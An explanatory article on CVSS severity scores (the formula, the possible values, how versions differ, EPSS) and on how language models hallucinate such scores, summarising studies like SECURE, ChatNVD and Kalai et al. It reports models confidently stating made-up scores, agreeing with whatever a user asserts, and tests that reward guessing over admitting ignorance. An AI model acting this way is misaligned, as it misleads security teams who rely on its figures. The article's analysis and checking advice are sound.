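# Hallucinated security severity scores in language-model answers, and how to catch them

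## What severity scores are and how they are calculated

A severity score is a number from 0 to 10 that rates how serious a software flaw is. Security teams usually have more flaws than they can fix at once, so they use the scores to help decide which to fix first. Some people now ask a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for a score and get a precise answer, such as 9.8 with an exploitability of 3.9. That answer may be correct, or it may be a hallucination, a made-up value that looks just like a real one. Made-up scores are easier to check than most hallucinations because most real scores are listed in a public database or follow from a published formula. Anyone who knows these sources can check a good share of scores in a minute or two.

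### Records, databases and the scoring standard

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is the public entry for one known flaw. Each record has a number, such as CVE-2023-0017, and a short description. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers. A CNA is often the company that makes the faulty product, and it may publish its own score with the record. For CVE-2023-0017, the CNA was the software company SAP. The CVE Program's *Improper access control in SAP NetweAver AS for Java* (2023) describes a hole in SAP's application server for Java programs that lets an attacker with no account attach to an open interface, read and change user data, and make services unavailable.

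The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, lists every CVE record and adds details to many, including scores from its own analysts. NIST used to aim to score every record but ended that policy in April 2026 (NIST, 2026), so some records have only the CNA's score or none.

SAP and NVD both score with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is owned by FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams. CVSS turns a set of judgements about a flaw into a number. Organisations normally publish the base score, which covers the flaw itself and assumes a reasonable worst case across the places where people run the software. Further metrics can adjust the base score for the state of attack tools and patches, or for one organisation's systems, but NVD does not supply them. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that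 CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk". For example, a flaw with a base score of 9.8 poses no risk to a company that does not run the product.

### The eight judgements behind a base score

In CVSS v3.1, which NVD adopted in September 2019, an assessor judges a vulnerability on eight metrics. Seven have numerical weights, and the eighth, Scope, determines which version of the formula applies. The weights below come from FIRST's specification.

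| Metric | What the assessor decides | Values and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How near the attacker has to be | Network 0.85; Adjacent 0.62; Local 0.55; Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77; High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; Low 0.62 (0.68 if Scope is Changed); High 0.27 (0.5 if Scope is Changed) |
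| User Interaction (UI) | Whether some other person has to do something | None 0.85; Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm can reach components under a different security authority | Unchanged or Changed; no weight |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much restricted information leaks | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can alter data | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
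| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can put the component out of service | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |

Scope is Changed if a flaw in one component lets the attacker harm something under a different security authority. A security authority is whatever controls access to a set of resources, such as an application, an operating system, or a sandbox for untrusted code. A database that serves only one application counts as part of that application, even if it has its own user accounts, so damage to it leaves Scope Unchanged.

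Several of the other definitions also differ from everyday usage. Attack Vector is Network even when the attacker must already be inside the corporate network. Attack Complexity doesn't measure the attacker's skill, since FIRST tells assessors to assume an attacker with advanced knowledge of the target. The need to trick a user into clicking on something counts under User Interaction, not Attack Complexity. An assessor or a model that applies the ordinary meanings of these terms can therefore pick the wrong value even after analyzing the flaw correctly.

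The chosen values go into a string called the vector. NVD's vector for the SAP flaw starts with a prefix that gives the CVSS version, followed by AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N for the first four metrics in the table, S:U for Scope, and C:H/I:H/A:H for the three kinds of impact. A slash precedes each metric. A valid vector includes each of the eight base metrics exactly once. As a condition of use, FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too, so that others can see how the score was derived. A chatbot answer that gives only "9.8" does not meet this condition, and readers cannot check the calculation without the vector.

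### The formula

The calculation runs through two intermediate figures. The exploitability subscore combines the first four metrics in the table, and the impact subscore combines the last three. In FIRST's specification the full v3.1 base equations are these:

```
Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact
  6.42 × ISS                                       if Scope is Unchanged
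  7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15    if Scope is Changed

Base score
  Impact ≤ 0:       0
  Scope Unchanged:  Roundup(min(Impact + Exploitability, 10))
  Scope Changed:    Roundup(min(1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), 10))
```

NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* has the same two branches for the base score, the same 1.08 multiplier and the same cap at 10.

FIRST's abbreviation ISS stands for "Impact Sub-Score", but databases publish the scaled figure on the next line as the impact subscore. For the SAP flaw, the ISS is 0.91 and the published impact subscore is 5.9. The 15 in the changed-Scope branch is an exponent, but plain-text copies of the formula can lose the superscript. Anyone who then multiplies by 15 gets a large negative impact for a severe flaw, and therefore a base score of 0.

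Roundup returns the smallest number with one decimal place that is equal to or higher than its input, so 4.02 becomes 4.1 while 4.00 stays at 4.0. Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly, which can cause errors. In many JavaScript implementations, 0.1 + 0.2 comes to 0.30000000000000004, which a naive Roundup would turn into 0.4 instead of 0.3. To discard the stray digits, FIRST suggests multiplying the input by 100,000 and taking the nearest whole number, then rounding up in whole-number arithmetic. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026), a study of how language models score bug reports, notes that the base equations in the older v3.0 differ from those in v3.1 only in how they define rounding.

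The constants in the formula (8.22, 3.25, the 15th power) have no meaning on their own. The group that maintains CVSS took real flaws, gave each a set of metric values, and agreed which combinations should count as low, medium, high or critical. It then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the parameters until the formula reproduced that ranking to within half a point of the intended level. A person or a model therefore can't derive the constants by reasoning about security, and has to get them from the specification, a program that contains them, or memory.

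### CVE-2023-0017 by hand

NVD's vector for the SAP flaw has the worst value for every metric except Scope. The exploitability subscore is:

```
8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
```

High impact on all three counts leaves a factor of 1 − 0.56 = 0.44 for each:

```
ISS    = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.9148
Impact = 6.42 × 0.9148          = 5.873
```

The sum is 9.760, which the Roundup function raises to a base score of 9.8. Rounded to one decimal place, the exploitability subscore is 3.9 and the impact subscore is 5.9. The NVD data for this flaw in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2023) has the same subscores and base score.

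SAP's own vector differs only in Availability, which is Low instead of High. The last factor of 0.44 becomes 0.78, which lowers ISS to 0.8490, impact to 5.451 and the sum to 9.338. Ordinary rounding would give 9.3, but SAP's published score is 9.4 because Roundup always rounds up. A score that is exactly 0.1 too low is a fair sign that a person or model used ordinary rounding.

Now take NVD's vector again and set Scope to Changed. Exploitability stays at 3.887, since the weight for Privileges Required: None is the same in both branches. Impact follows the longer equation:

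```
Impact = 7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)^15
       = 6.661 − 0.614
       = 6.048
```

The two subscores add up to 9.935. Multiplying by 1.08 gives 10.730, which is capped at 10, so the base score is 10.0. Someone who uses the new impact equation but forgets the 1.08 still gets 10.0, because 9.935 rounds up, and someone who applies the 1.08 to the old sum of 9.760 gets 10.54, which is also capped at 10. The result is 9.8 only if the calculation ignores Scope altogether.

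### Which values are possible

The weights limit the values a v3.1 figure can take. Exploitability is highest when all four of its metrics have their largest weights, as in the SAP example, so it never exceeds 3.9. With Scope Unchanged, it is lowest, at 0.12, for an attack that needs physical access, difficult conditions, high privileges and a user's help.

Impact has even less room. The formula treats Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability alike, so only the number of High and Low values matters. For each Scope setting there are just nine combinations that do any harm:

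| High and Low values among C, I and A | Impact, Scope Unchanged | Impact, Scope Changed |
|---|---|---|
| One Low | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Two Low | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Three Low | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| One High | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| One High, one Low | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| One High, two Low | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Two High | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Two High, one Low | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Three High | 5.9 | 6.0 |

In v3.1, an impact subscore therefore cannot be above 6.0. It also cannot be 5.0 or 4.5, though either value would look ordinary in a chatbot's answer.

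The smallest non-zero base score comes from the least exploitable flaw with a single Low impact. With Scope Unchanged, that is 1.412 + 0.121 = 1.533, which rounds up to 1.6. With Scope Changed, the same flaw scores 1.8. No v3.1 base score lies between 0.1 and 1.5, although the official band for Low severity starts at 0.1. With Scope Unchanged, the two subscores add up to at most 9.760, which rounds up to 9.8. A score of 9.9 or 10.0 therefore requires Scope Changed, and is wrong if the vector contains S:U (Scope Unchanged).

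A figure outside these limits cannot be a v3.1 score, but an invented figure may still fall within them. A score also gives little information about the vector behind it, because the metrics allow 2,592 combinations and FIRST counts only 101 possible numbers from 0.0 to 10.0, some of which never occur. For instance, moving SAP's Low from Availability to Confidentiality would describe a different flaw with the same score of 9.4.

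### Why a score needs its version

All of these limits apply to version 3. *A Complete Guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 2.0*, by Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky, describes version 2, which also has a base score from 0 to 10, but whose subscores run to about 10 as well. In NVD's *CVSS v2.0 Equations*, exploitability is 20 times the product of three weights, at most 20 × 1 × 0.71 × 0.704 = 9.997. The maximum impact is 10.41 × (1 − 0.34³), slightly over 10. The base score is a weighted combination of the two subscores, whereas v3.1 adds them.

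An exploitability subscore of 8.6 is normal in v2, where it describes a network attack of medium complexity that needs no login, but impossible in v3.1, where the maximum is 3.9. A subscore of 3.9 is easier to misread because it occurs in both versions. In v3.1 it describes a flaw that anyone on the network can easily exploit. In v2 it describes an easy attack that needs no login but does need local access to the machine (20 × 0.395 × 0.71 × 0.704 = 3.949, or 3.9 to one decimal place).

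The highest possible exploitability subscore in CVSS v3.1 is 3.9, so a reader who takes it as "3.9 out of 10" wrongly concludes that a flaw is hard to attack when it is among the easiest.

The severity levels also differ between versions. In v3.x, a base score of 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High and 9.0 to 10.0 is Critical. Version 2 has no Critical level, and NVD labels every v2 score from 7.0 to 10.0 High.

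Version 4.0 keeps the 0-to-10 scale and the v3.x levels but no longer adds two subscores together. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that v4.0 instead groups the metrics into six sets, combines the results for those sets into a short code called the MacroVector, and takes the score from a lookup table. An answer that gives a "v4.0 exploitability subscore" in the v3.1 sense is therefore giving a value that does not exist in v4.0. Threat information also plays a larger part in v4.0. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification for v4.0, a score from base metrics alone assumes the highest severity for everything the assessor has left out.

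The SAP flaw has several CVSS scores. NVD's v3.1 score is 9.8 and SAP's is 9.4, while the security company Tenable's *CVE-2023-0017* (2023) lists a v2 score of 10. (NVD stopped producing v2 scores in July 2022, six months before the flaw's record came out, so the 10 presumably came from elsewhere.) NVD's *CVE-2023-0017 Detail* (2023) has no NVD assessment for v4.0. Since there are at least three defensible answers for the flaw's CVSS score, readers can't properly check a model's answer unless it includes the version and source.

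### Exploitability and the chance of exploitation

A CVSS score often appears alongside a score from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). According to FIRST's *What is EPSS?* page, this statistical model estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. EPSS is easy to confuse with the CVSS exploitability subscore because FIRST hosts both systems and its *Frequently Asked Questions* calls EPSS "a measure of exploitability".

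The exploitability subscore describes how easy an attack would be, on a scale that ends at 3.9, and stays the same unless someone revises the vector. EPSS, by contrast, is a probability between 0 and 1 that FIRST updates every day. It draws on evidence such as available exploit code and doesn't estimate the damage. The SAP flaw has the highest possible exploitability subscore, but its EPSS value on 8 October 2026 was 0.157, or roughly one chance in six, according to *CVE-2023-0017 (GCVE-0-2023-0017)* (2023), a listing by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre.

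EPSS also gives a percentile, the share of all flaws that score the same or lower. For the SAP flaw, it was 0.968 on that October day. The probability and the percentile both lie between 0 and 1, so an answer that confuses them can report a 16% chance of exploitation as 97%. The percentile can also change while the probability stays the same. GCVE's entry for 24 July has the same probability, 0.157, but a percentile of 0.965.

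No one can recalculate an EPSS value by hand. The model has used hundreds of variables since version 2, and FIRST offers no offline calculator and does not share the underlying data or code. The only way to confirm a figure is to look it up for the right date. Version 5 came out in June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVE records, according to *EPSS V5 Is Here* by Empirical Security, which trains and runs the model.

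### How a score gets into an answer

A language model can arrive at "9.8" by four routes, and the useful check depends on the route.

A language model can state a severity score from memory. For example, when someone asks for the base score of CVE-2023-0017, a model without access to a database generates a number from what it learned in training.

A language model can read the score from a record that the user or a search tool has supplied. *ChatNVD* (Chopra, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) tested this case by putting a flaw's full NVD record into the prompt and asking for its exploitability, impact or base score, so the model only had to copy the right field.

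A language model can calculate a severity score from a vector, either by working through the formula or by running a program that does so. It can also judge the score from a description of the flaw, either by choosing a value for each metric or by going straight to a number. Judging is the only option for a new flaw that nobody has scored yet, and the only method where experts might reasonably disagree about the result.

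It isn't always clear from an answer how a model produced its score, and a model can mix methods. Feng and colleagues gave models a report and asked for a vector and a score. One model chose a vector that scores 10.0 but answered 9.8 because it relied on a value it "remembered" from an official calculator.

### Hallucinated and misjudged values

A hallucinated value is a number stated as fact that neither a record nor a correct calculation supports. A misjudged value is a score the model calculated from a description that differs from the reference score, usually NVD's or the vendor's. Suppose a model, given the description of the SAP flaw, sets Privileges Required to Low, meaning that the attacker needs a basic user account. Exploitability then drops to 2.835 and the base score to 8.8, which is High instead of Critical. The Low setting is a misjudgement because the description includes the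 word "unauthenticated", but the arithmetic is correct and a reader who sees the vector can find the mistake. If the model writes "NVD rates this flaw 8.8", the same number is a hallucination, because NVD has published no such score.

Miscopied and miscalculated figures count as hallucinated under this definition whenever the model presents them as fact. Chopra and colleagues use the term only for fabricated information and count omissions separately, so their figures need some care when compared with those from other studies. If a model guesses 9.8 without any information about the record, and the record lists 9.8, the number is supported and does not count as hallucinated.

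Misjudgement is harder to identify because it depends on the reference score. The description of the SAP flaw says that an attacker could "make services within the system unavailable". Under FIRST's definitions, Availability is High if the attacker can fully deny access to the component, and Low if service suffers without a complete or directly serious loss. The description doesn't make clear which applies. SAP, which knows its own product, chose Low. NVD, whose general policy is to assume the worst where details are missing, chose High. An earlier copy of the NVD page for this flaw says that its scores differ from a CNA's most often because public detail is lacking. If a model answers 9.4 based on the same description, its answer is off by 0.4 when compared with NVD's score but matches SAP's.

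## Scores a model states from memory

A chatbot with no search tool and no copy of the record can give a base score for CVE-2023-0017, the SAP flaw, only from memory. A language model generates text by repeatedly adding a likely continuation of the text so far. In security writing, a number with one decimal place almost always follows the words "CVSS base score", so a model easily learns to produce one, but learning which number goes with which flaw is much harder.

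A CVE number is a year followed by a serial number, and neither part depends on how severe the flaw is. A model therefore can't work out the severity score from the number, and has to guess unless it has memorised the score. CVE Numbering Authorities reserve numbers in blocks, so neighbouring numbers often belong to the same vendor, and a model may name the right vendor but describe the wrong flaw.

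Scores stated from memory should be most accurate for flaws that many people have written about. Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228), a flaw in a popular logging library, made news worldwide, and many articles give its score of 10.0. Most other CVEs never got that attention, and their scores appear mainly in vulnerability databases and on sites that copy those databases.

Real severity scores cluster on a few values, such as 7.5 and 9.8, so a model that has learned only which scores are common will sometimes guess correctly. A few correct answers therefore don't show that a model has memorised individual scores. A fair test of recall would compare the model's accuracy with that of a program that always gives the most common score.

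### Why training leads to made-up facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain such guesses in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* as a statistical effect of how developers train and test models. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Like a birthday, a severity score has a format that is easy to learn and a value that can't be inferred from the name.

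Their argument starts with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which developers fit a model to a huge collection of text. They show that even if this text contained no errors, the resulting "base model" would still produce errors. The proof compares generating statements with the easier task of sorting them into valid and invalid. Half of the statements to sort are true and of the kind found in the training text, and half are random errors. Any language model can do the sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones gives some probability to the false ones, so it sometimes generates them. Apart from small corrections, the error rate in generated text is at least twice the error rate in sorting.

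For facts that follow no pattern, the authors derive a more concrete bound. They call a question a singleton if the training data answers it exactly once. With probability of at least 99%, a base model's error rate satisfies:

```
error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ
```

Here s is the share of training examples that are singletons, W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives a 30% probability are right about 30% of the time. Pretraining tends to keep δ small.

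The bound uses singletons because of an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a large sample appear only once, then about a fifth of the items still to come will be new. A base model can't know the answers to new questions, but it gives answers about as often as its training text does, and nearly all its answers to new questions are wrong. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

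Suppose the singleton share for severity scores is 20%, each flaw has 100 possible wrong scores, and the model is perfectly calibrated. With 100 million training examples, the corrections lower the bound from 20% to about 16.5% (0.20 − 0.02 − 0.015). With 1 million examples, they lower it to about 6%. The 20% is only an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured the actual share.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

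After pretraining, developers can train a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Suppose a model's best guess at a severity score has a 15% chance of being right. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, guessing averages 0.15 points and declining to answer gets zero. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing averages 0.15 − 0.85 × 3 = −2.4 points, so declining is better. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, of which nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

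The journal version of the argument adds an experiment. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave four models the 4,326 factual questions of a test called SimpleQA. They reported each model's score with and without a one-point penalty for wrong answers, and the shares in this table follow from those scores:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
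|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.5 comes last on accuracy, but with the one-point penalty it moves ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4 because it declined a third of the questions. A developer who looks only at accuracy would see that caution as a weakness. The paper therefore recommends that tests state the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high.

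### How far the argument applies to severity scores

The theory fits severity scores less well than birthdays. It assumes that every possible answer is equally likely, but real scores cluster. It also predicts a high error rate only if many facts appear just once, but databases copy CVE records from one another, so a flaw's score can appear several times. For example, at least three sites list a score for the SAP flaw.

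Kalai and colleagues discuss a similar case in the 2026 paper. Books and articles are usually mentioned several times, on the author's web page and in other people's reference lists, so few of them should be singletons. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. This doesn't contradict the bound, which is only a minimum, but something else must cause those errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The same could well be true of severity scores, in which case repeating a record in the training text would not guarantee good recall.

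*Innovation* (2026), a theory paper, raises another objection, which is that an earlier version of the framework, by Kalai and Vempala, does not define truth separately from the training text. A statement counts as a fact if it appears in the kind of documents the model was trained on. A wrong score that many websites had copied would therefore be a fact, and a correct score that nobody had published would be a hallucination. The 2025 paper defines errors separately but assumes that the training text contains none. Real vulnerability data is messier, because a flaw can have more than one genuine score. The SAP flaw has both a 9.8 and a 9.4, and a model that gives the 9.4 but attributes it to NVD is still wrong.

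Guessing raises a model's score on most tests, but this does not show that test scores are the main reason why models guess. Some developers already train their models to decline to answer some questions. Google, for instance, reported that training examples that encourage refusals improved factual accuracy in its Gemma 2 models. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, although the popular tests had hardly changed.

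The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues gives a simple counterexample to some researchers' claim that hallucination is inevitable. It describes a system that answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be practical for severity scores. It would look up the published score, calculate a score if it had a vector, and otherwise decline to answer.

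### How models recognise familiar names

Some models have an internal signal for whether they know about something. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Google's Gemma 2 models, using a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only for known items, and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the features for unknown items was active for "Michael Joordan" but not for "Michael Jordan".

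When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature in the smallest model, it refused nearly every question, even about famous players. When they strengthened the "known" feature instead, refusals fell slightly, and the model made up details about a player who doesn't exist. The larger Gemma model and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

The AI company Anthropic found something similar in its model Claude, which declines to answer by default. A sense of familiarity switches this refusal off, and can do so by mistake. One review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's paper on this research, gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even if the model lacks the relevant facts.

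This is good evidence about names, but Ferrando and colleagues didn't test identifiers such as CVE numbers. The opening "CVE-2021-" may look familiar to a model whatever digits follow, though this is an untested guess. If so, the model would find it harder to recognize that a flaw is unknown to it than to spot a misspelt athlete's name.

### A test with real and invented CVE numbers

Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, tested how ChatGPT responds to a CVE number alone. They took 100 real numbers at random from GitHub's security advisory database, then generated 100 fake numbers in the same format and kept only those missing from NVD. For each number, they asked ChatGPT for a title, the affected product, a severity level, the type of weakness, a publication date and a description.

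One evaluator then judged whether somebody might believe each advisory, and found 96% of those for real numbers and 97% of those for fake numbers believable. For the real numbers, the evaluator also compared ChatGPT's description with the original. Of the 100 descriptions, 95 were totally different, three were quite different and two were somewhat different. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly whether the fake numbers were real, it didn't flag any of them.

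The paper also reports the reverse test. Given the text of a real advisory, ChatGPT named the correct CVE number in 94 of 100 cases. Given the advisories it had written for real numbers, it returned the original number only once. When it was given the advisories it had written for fake numbers, 10% of the CVE numbers it returned belonged to real flaws. The 94% is surprising because ChatGPT almost always failed to describe a flaw from its number, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. A chatbot that can identify a flaw from its description may still be useless when it has only the number.

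The study has clear limits. The researchers tested ChatGPT between April and June 2024, but the paper doesn't specify the version. Their prompt asked for only the labelled fields, which left ChatGPT little room to express doubt. "Believable" is also a loose standard, and only one person judged it. That evaluator could mark an advisory down if its publication year differed from the year in the CVE number, even though the paper's own example of a real advisory, for CVE-2016-3722, is dated 2022.

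More importantly for severity scores, the researchers asked for a severity level but never checked it, and they didn't ask for a base score. The result is still relevant because if ChatGPT describes the wrong flaw, any severity it gives is for that wrong flaw and matches the record only by chance, though chance matches would be common with just four levels.

Anyone can repeat part of this test on a current chatbot by asking for the score of a CVE number that doesn't exist. Any score it gives is made up. Declining to give one is a good sign, but the chatbot could still give the wrong score for a real flaw.

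### Flaws newer than the training data

If a flaw became public after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, the model has nothing to recall, so a score from memory must be a guess. *SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would decline to guess in this situation. It used 466 true-or-false statements about CVE records from 2024, after the cutoffs of all seven models tested. One statement was that exploiting CVE-2024-0017 requires user interaction, which is one of the eight judgements behind a base score. The prompt told the models to answer "X" if they didn't know, and without the record "X" was the only correct answer. In a second task, the researchers supplied the record with the statement.

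| Model | Training data up to | Answered "don't know" without the record | Correct with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | Dec 2023 | 87.9% | 87.6% |
| Gemini-Pro | Nov 2023 | 86.7% | 83.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Sept 2021 | 69.3% | 79.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Sept 2021 | 57.1% | 64.2% |
| Llama3-8B | Mar 2023 | 56.4% | 82.8% |
| Llama3-70B | Dec 2023 | 27.1% | 85.2% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | Sept 2021 | 8.4% | 78.3% |

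These models are now outdated, but the pattern is still instructive. A model's general ability had little to do with whether it admitted not knowing. Llama3-70B did better than the smaller Llama3 model when it had the record, but was only half as likely to say "don't know" without the record. When models did guess, they mostly agreed with the statement they were given. A user who asks "CVE-2024-0017 is a 9.8, right?" may therefore get a yes that is no evidence the score is correct.

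General security knowledge did not predict how well a model did on this test either. ChatGPT-3.5 correctly answered 83% to 84% of multiple-choice questions on common attack techniques and types of weakness, which many documents cover. However, a model that always answered "X" would get full marks on the statements without records, so scores on those statements measure how often a model declined to answer, but not how well it could tell known flaws from unknown ones.

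The year in a CVE number only roughly indicates whether a flaw was published before the cutoff, because an organisation can reserve a number long before it publishes the details. Even for older flaws, a remembered score may be out of date if NVD or the vendor has since revised it. EPSS values change daily, so a model can give today's value from memory only by luck.

### Tests of current models

No published test appears to measure how often current models recall severity scores without search. Recent studies of scoring instead test whether a model can judge a flaw from its description. *From Description to Score* (2025) removed the CVE numbers to limit the role of memory, and *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) also starts from descriptions. Woo (2026), in *Hallucinations at the Firewall*, plans to study invented CVE numbers and incorrect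 severity ratings but has not reported results.

The closest evidence comes from general knowledge tests such as SimpleQA, on which the four models above answered 28% to 47% of the questions incorrectly. Kalai and colleagues ran the models with default settings, so this was not strictly a test of memory. All four models have newer successors. These tests don't measure the error rate for severity scores, which could be higher or lower.

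The blog post *Leave AI Slop out of CVE; Humans Make Mistakes Just Fine* describes several automated Twitter accounts that posted wrong CVE numbers. One announced a serious flaw in the Apache web server under a bogus number, and another got both the number and the vendor wrong. The post is openly hostile to AI and doesn't count how often such errors occur. A quick lookup can miss this kind of mistake. If a model attaches the wrong number to a flaw, the database may return a genuine score for a different flaw, and only someone who also reads the description will notice.

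### What web search changes

A chatbot with web search can find the record and copy the score instead of recalling it, even if the score was published after the chatbot's training cutoff. This is a big improvement for published scores, provided the chatbot runs the search and opens the right page.

Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because ordinary grading still rewards a guess when a search finds no clear answer, as Kalai and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper. For severity scores, such failures may become more common, because NIST no longer aims to score every record. If someone asks for NVD's score and NVD hasn't published one, the model should say so, but it might present the vendor's score as NVD's or make one up. Search also doesn't prevent arithmetic errors when a model calculates a score itself.

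The search can also return the wrong text. Bhusal and colleagues gave Llama3-8B a retrieval system, which looks up passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt. The model's accuracy on questions about attack techniques rose from 82.1% to 86.6%, but its accuracy on the statements about CVE records fell from 82.8% to 60.5%. The researchers suspect that the system picked irrelevant passages and missed the important ones. Their 2024 system was simple, and current search tools are probably better. But CVE records are still easy to mix up because many describe similar flaws in the same product under nearly identical numbers.

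A user should therefore ask for a link to the record along with the score, then open the link. If the chatbot can't provide a working link, the score may have come from memory, and the user should treat it as a guess even if it looks plausible.

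## Scores a model reads from a record it has been given

When the CVE record is in its prompt, a model only has to copy the score, which is much easier than recalling it. Models still sometimes copy a neighbouring field, overlook the right one, or read a record that belongs to another flaw.

### The ChatNVD test

Chopra and colleagues built ChatNVD, a chatbot that answers questions about NVD data, and tested it with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's LLaMA 3. The paper first came out in December 2024, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models, but the kinds of error are still useful to know.

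A script picked 25 records at random, in five batches of five. It asked five questions about each flaw, covering its publication date, description, exploitability score, impact score and base score. Every prompt contained the full record in JSON, a text format that labels each value with a field name. A second script compared the answers with the record. For CVE-2016-9733, a flaw in IBM's Team Concert software, the correct scores were 2.3 for exploitability, 2.7 for impact and 5.4 for the base score.

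The researchers sorted the failures into hallucinations (invented information), omissions (incomplete information) and processing failures (the model couldn't handle the input). The last two columns below are derived from their failure counts and their accuracy figures for the five batches.

| Model | Hallucinations | Omissions | Processing failures | Total of 125 | Error rate from failures | Error rate from batch accuracy |
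|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 | 18 | 13 | 40 | 32.0% | 18.0% |
| LLaMA 3 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 27 | 21.6% | 25.0% |

Gemini's accuracy on impact scores was 0.64, well below its average of 0.82 across the batches. LLaMA 3 got two of the 25 impact scores wrong and gave no answer for four more, which leaves 19 correct. The two wrong answers matter more than the four missing ones, because a user can see when a score is missing but not when a plausible number came from the wrong place.

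Some omissions were due more to the prompt than to the model. When the researchers' first prompt asked for a description, Gemini gave only a link to NVD. It gave the full description after they added clearer instructions.

### Problems with the ChatNVD figures

Two wrong answers out of 25 is 8%, but with so few questions the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 25%. For GPT-4o mini's two hallucinations in 125 answers, it runs from about 0.4% to 6%. This second interval is too narrow, because the 125 questions cover only 25 records and one difficult record can lead to five wrong answers.

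The accuracy figures also don't fit the scoring method the paper describes, in which an answer either matches the record or doesn't. A batch has 25 questions, so its accuracy should be a multiple of 0.04. GPT-4o mini's accuracy in the first batch was 0.97, which would mean 24.25 correct answers. Seven of the 15 batch figures aren't multiples of 0.04. The researchers probably gave partial credit, perhaps for descriptions that were nearly complete.

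Partial credit would explain why GPT-4o mini and Gemini have more failures than their accuracy implies, but it can't explain LLaMA 3's figures. LLaMA 3's 27 failures could lose it at most 27 points out of 125, or 21.6%, yet its batch accuracies imply a loss of 25%. Gemini also had the most failures, even though LLaMA 3 had the lowest accuracy.

Another version of the paper gives different results again. In that version, GPT-4o mini answered all 125 questions correctly, LLaMA 3 answered 107 correctly, and Gemini answered 100 correctly. All its batch figures are multiples of 0.04.

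The study is therefore decent evidence that models sometimes miscopy a score from a record they have been given, and that GPT-4o mini did so less often than the other two. It can't support a precise error rate for any of the three.

### Records that are too long

One record in the fifth batch, CVE-2022-33248, was about 98,000 characters long, or roughly 31,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). LLaMA 3 and Gemini failed all five questions about it, while GPT-4o mini answered all five correctly.

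Chopra and colleagues blame the record's size. This makes sense for LLaMA 3, whose context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) held only 8,000 tokens, so most of the record can't have fitted. GPT-4o mini's window held 128,000 tokens. Google designed Gemini 1.5 for far longer inputs than that, so a full window can't be the reason Gemini failed.

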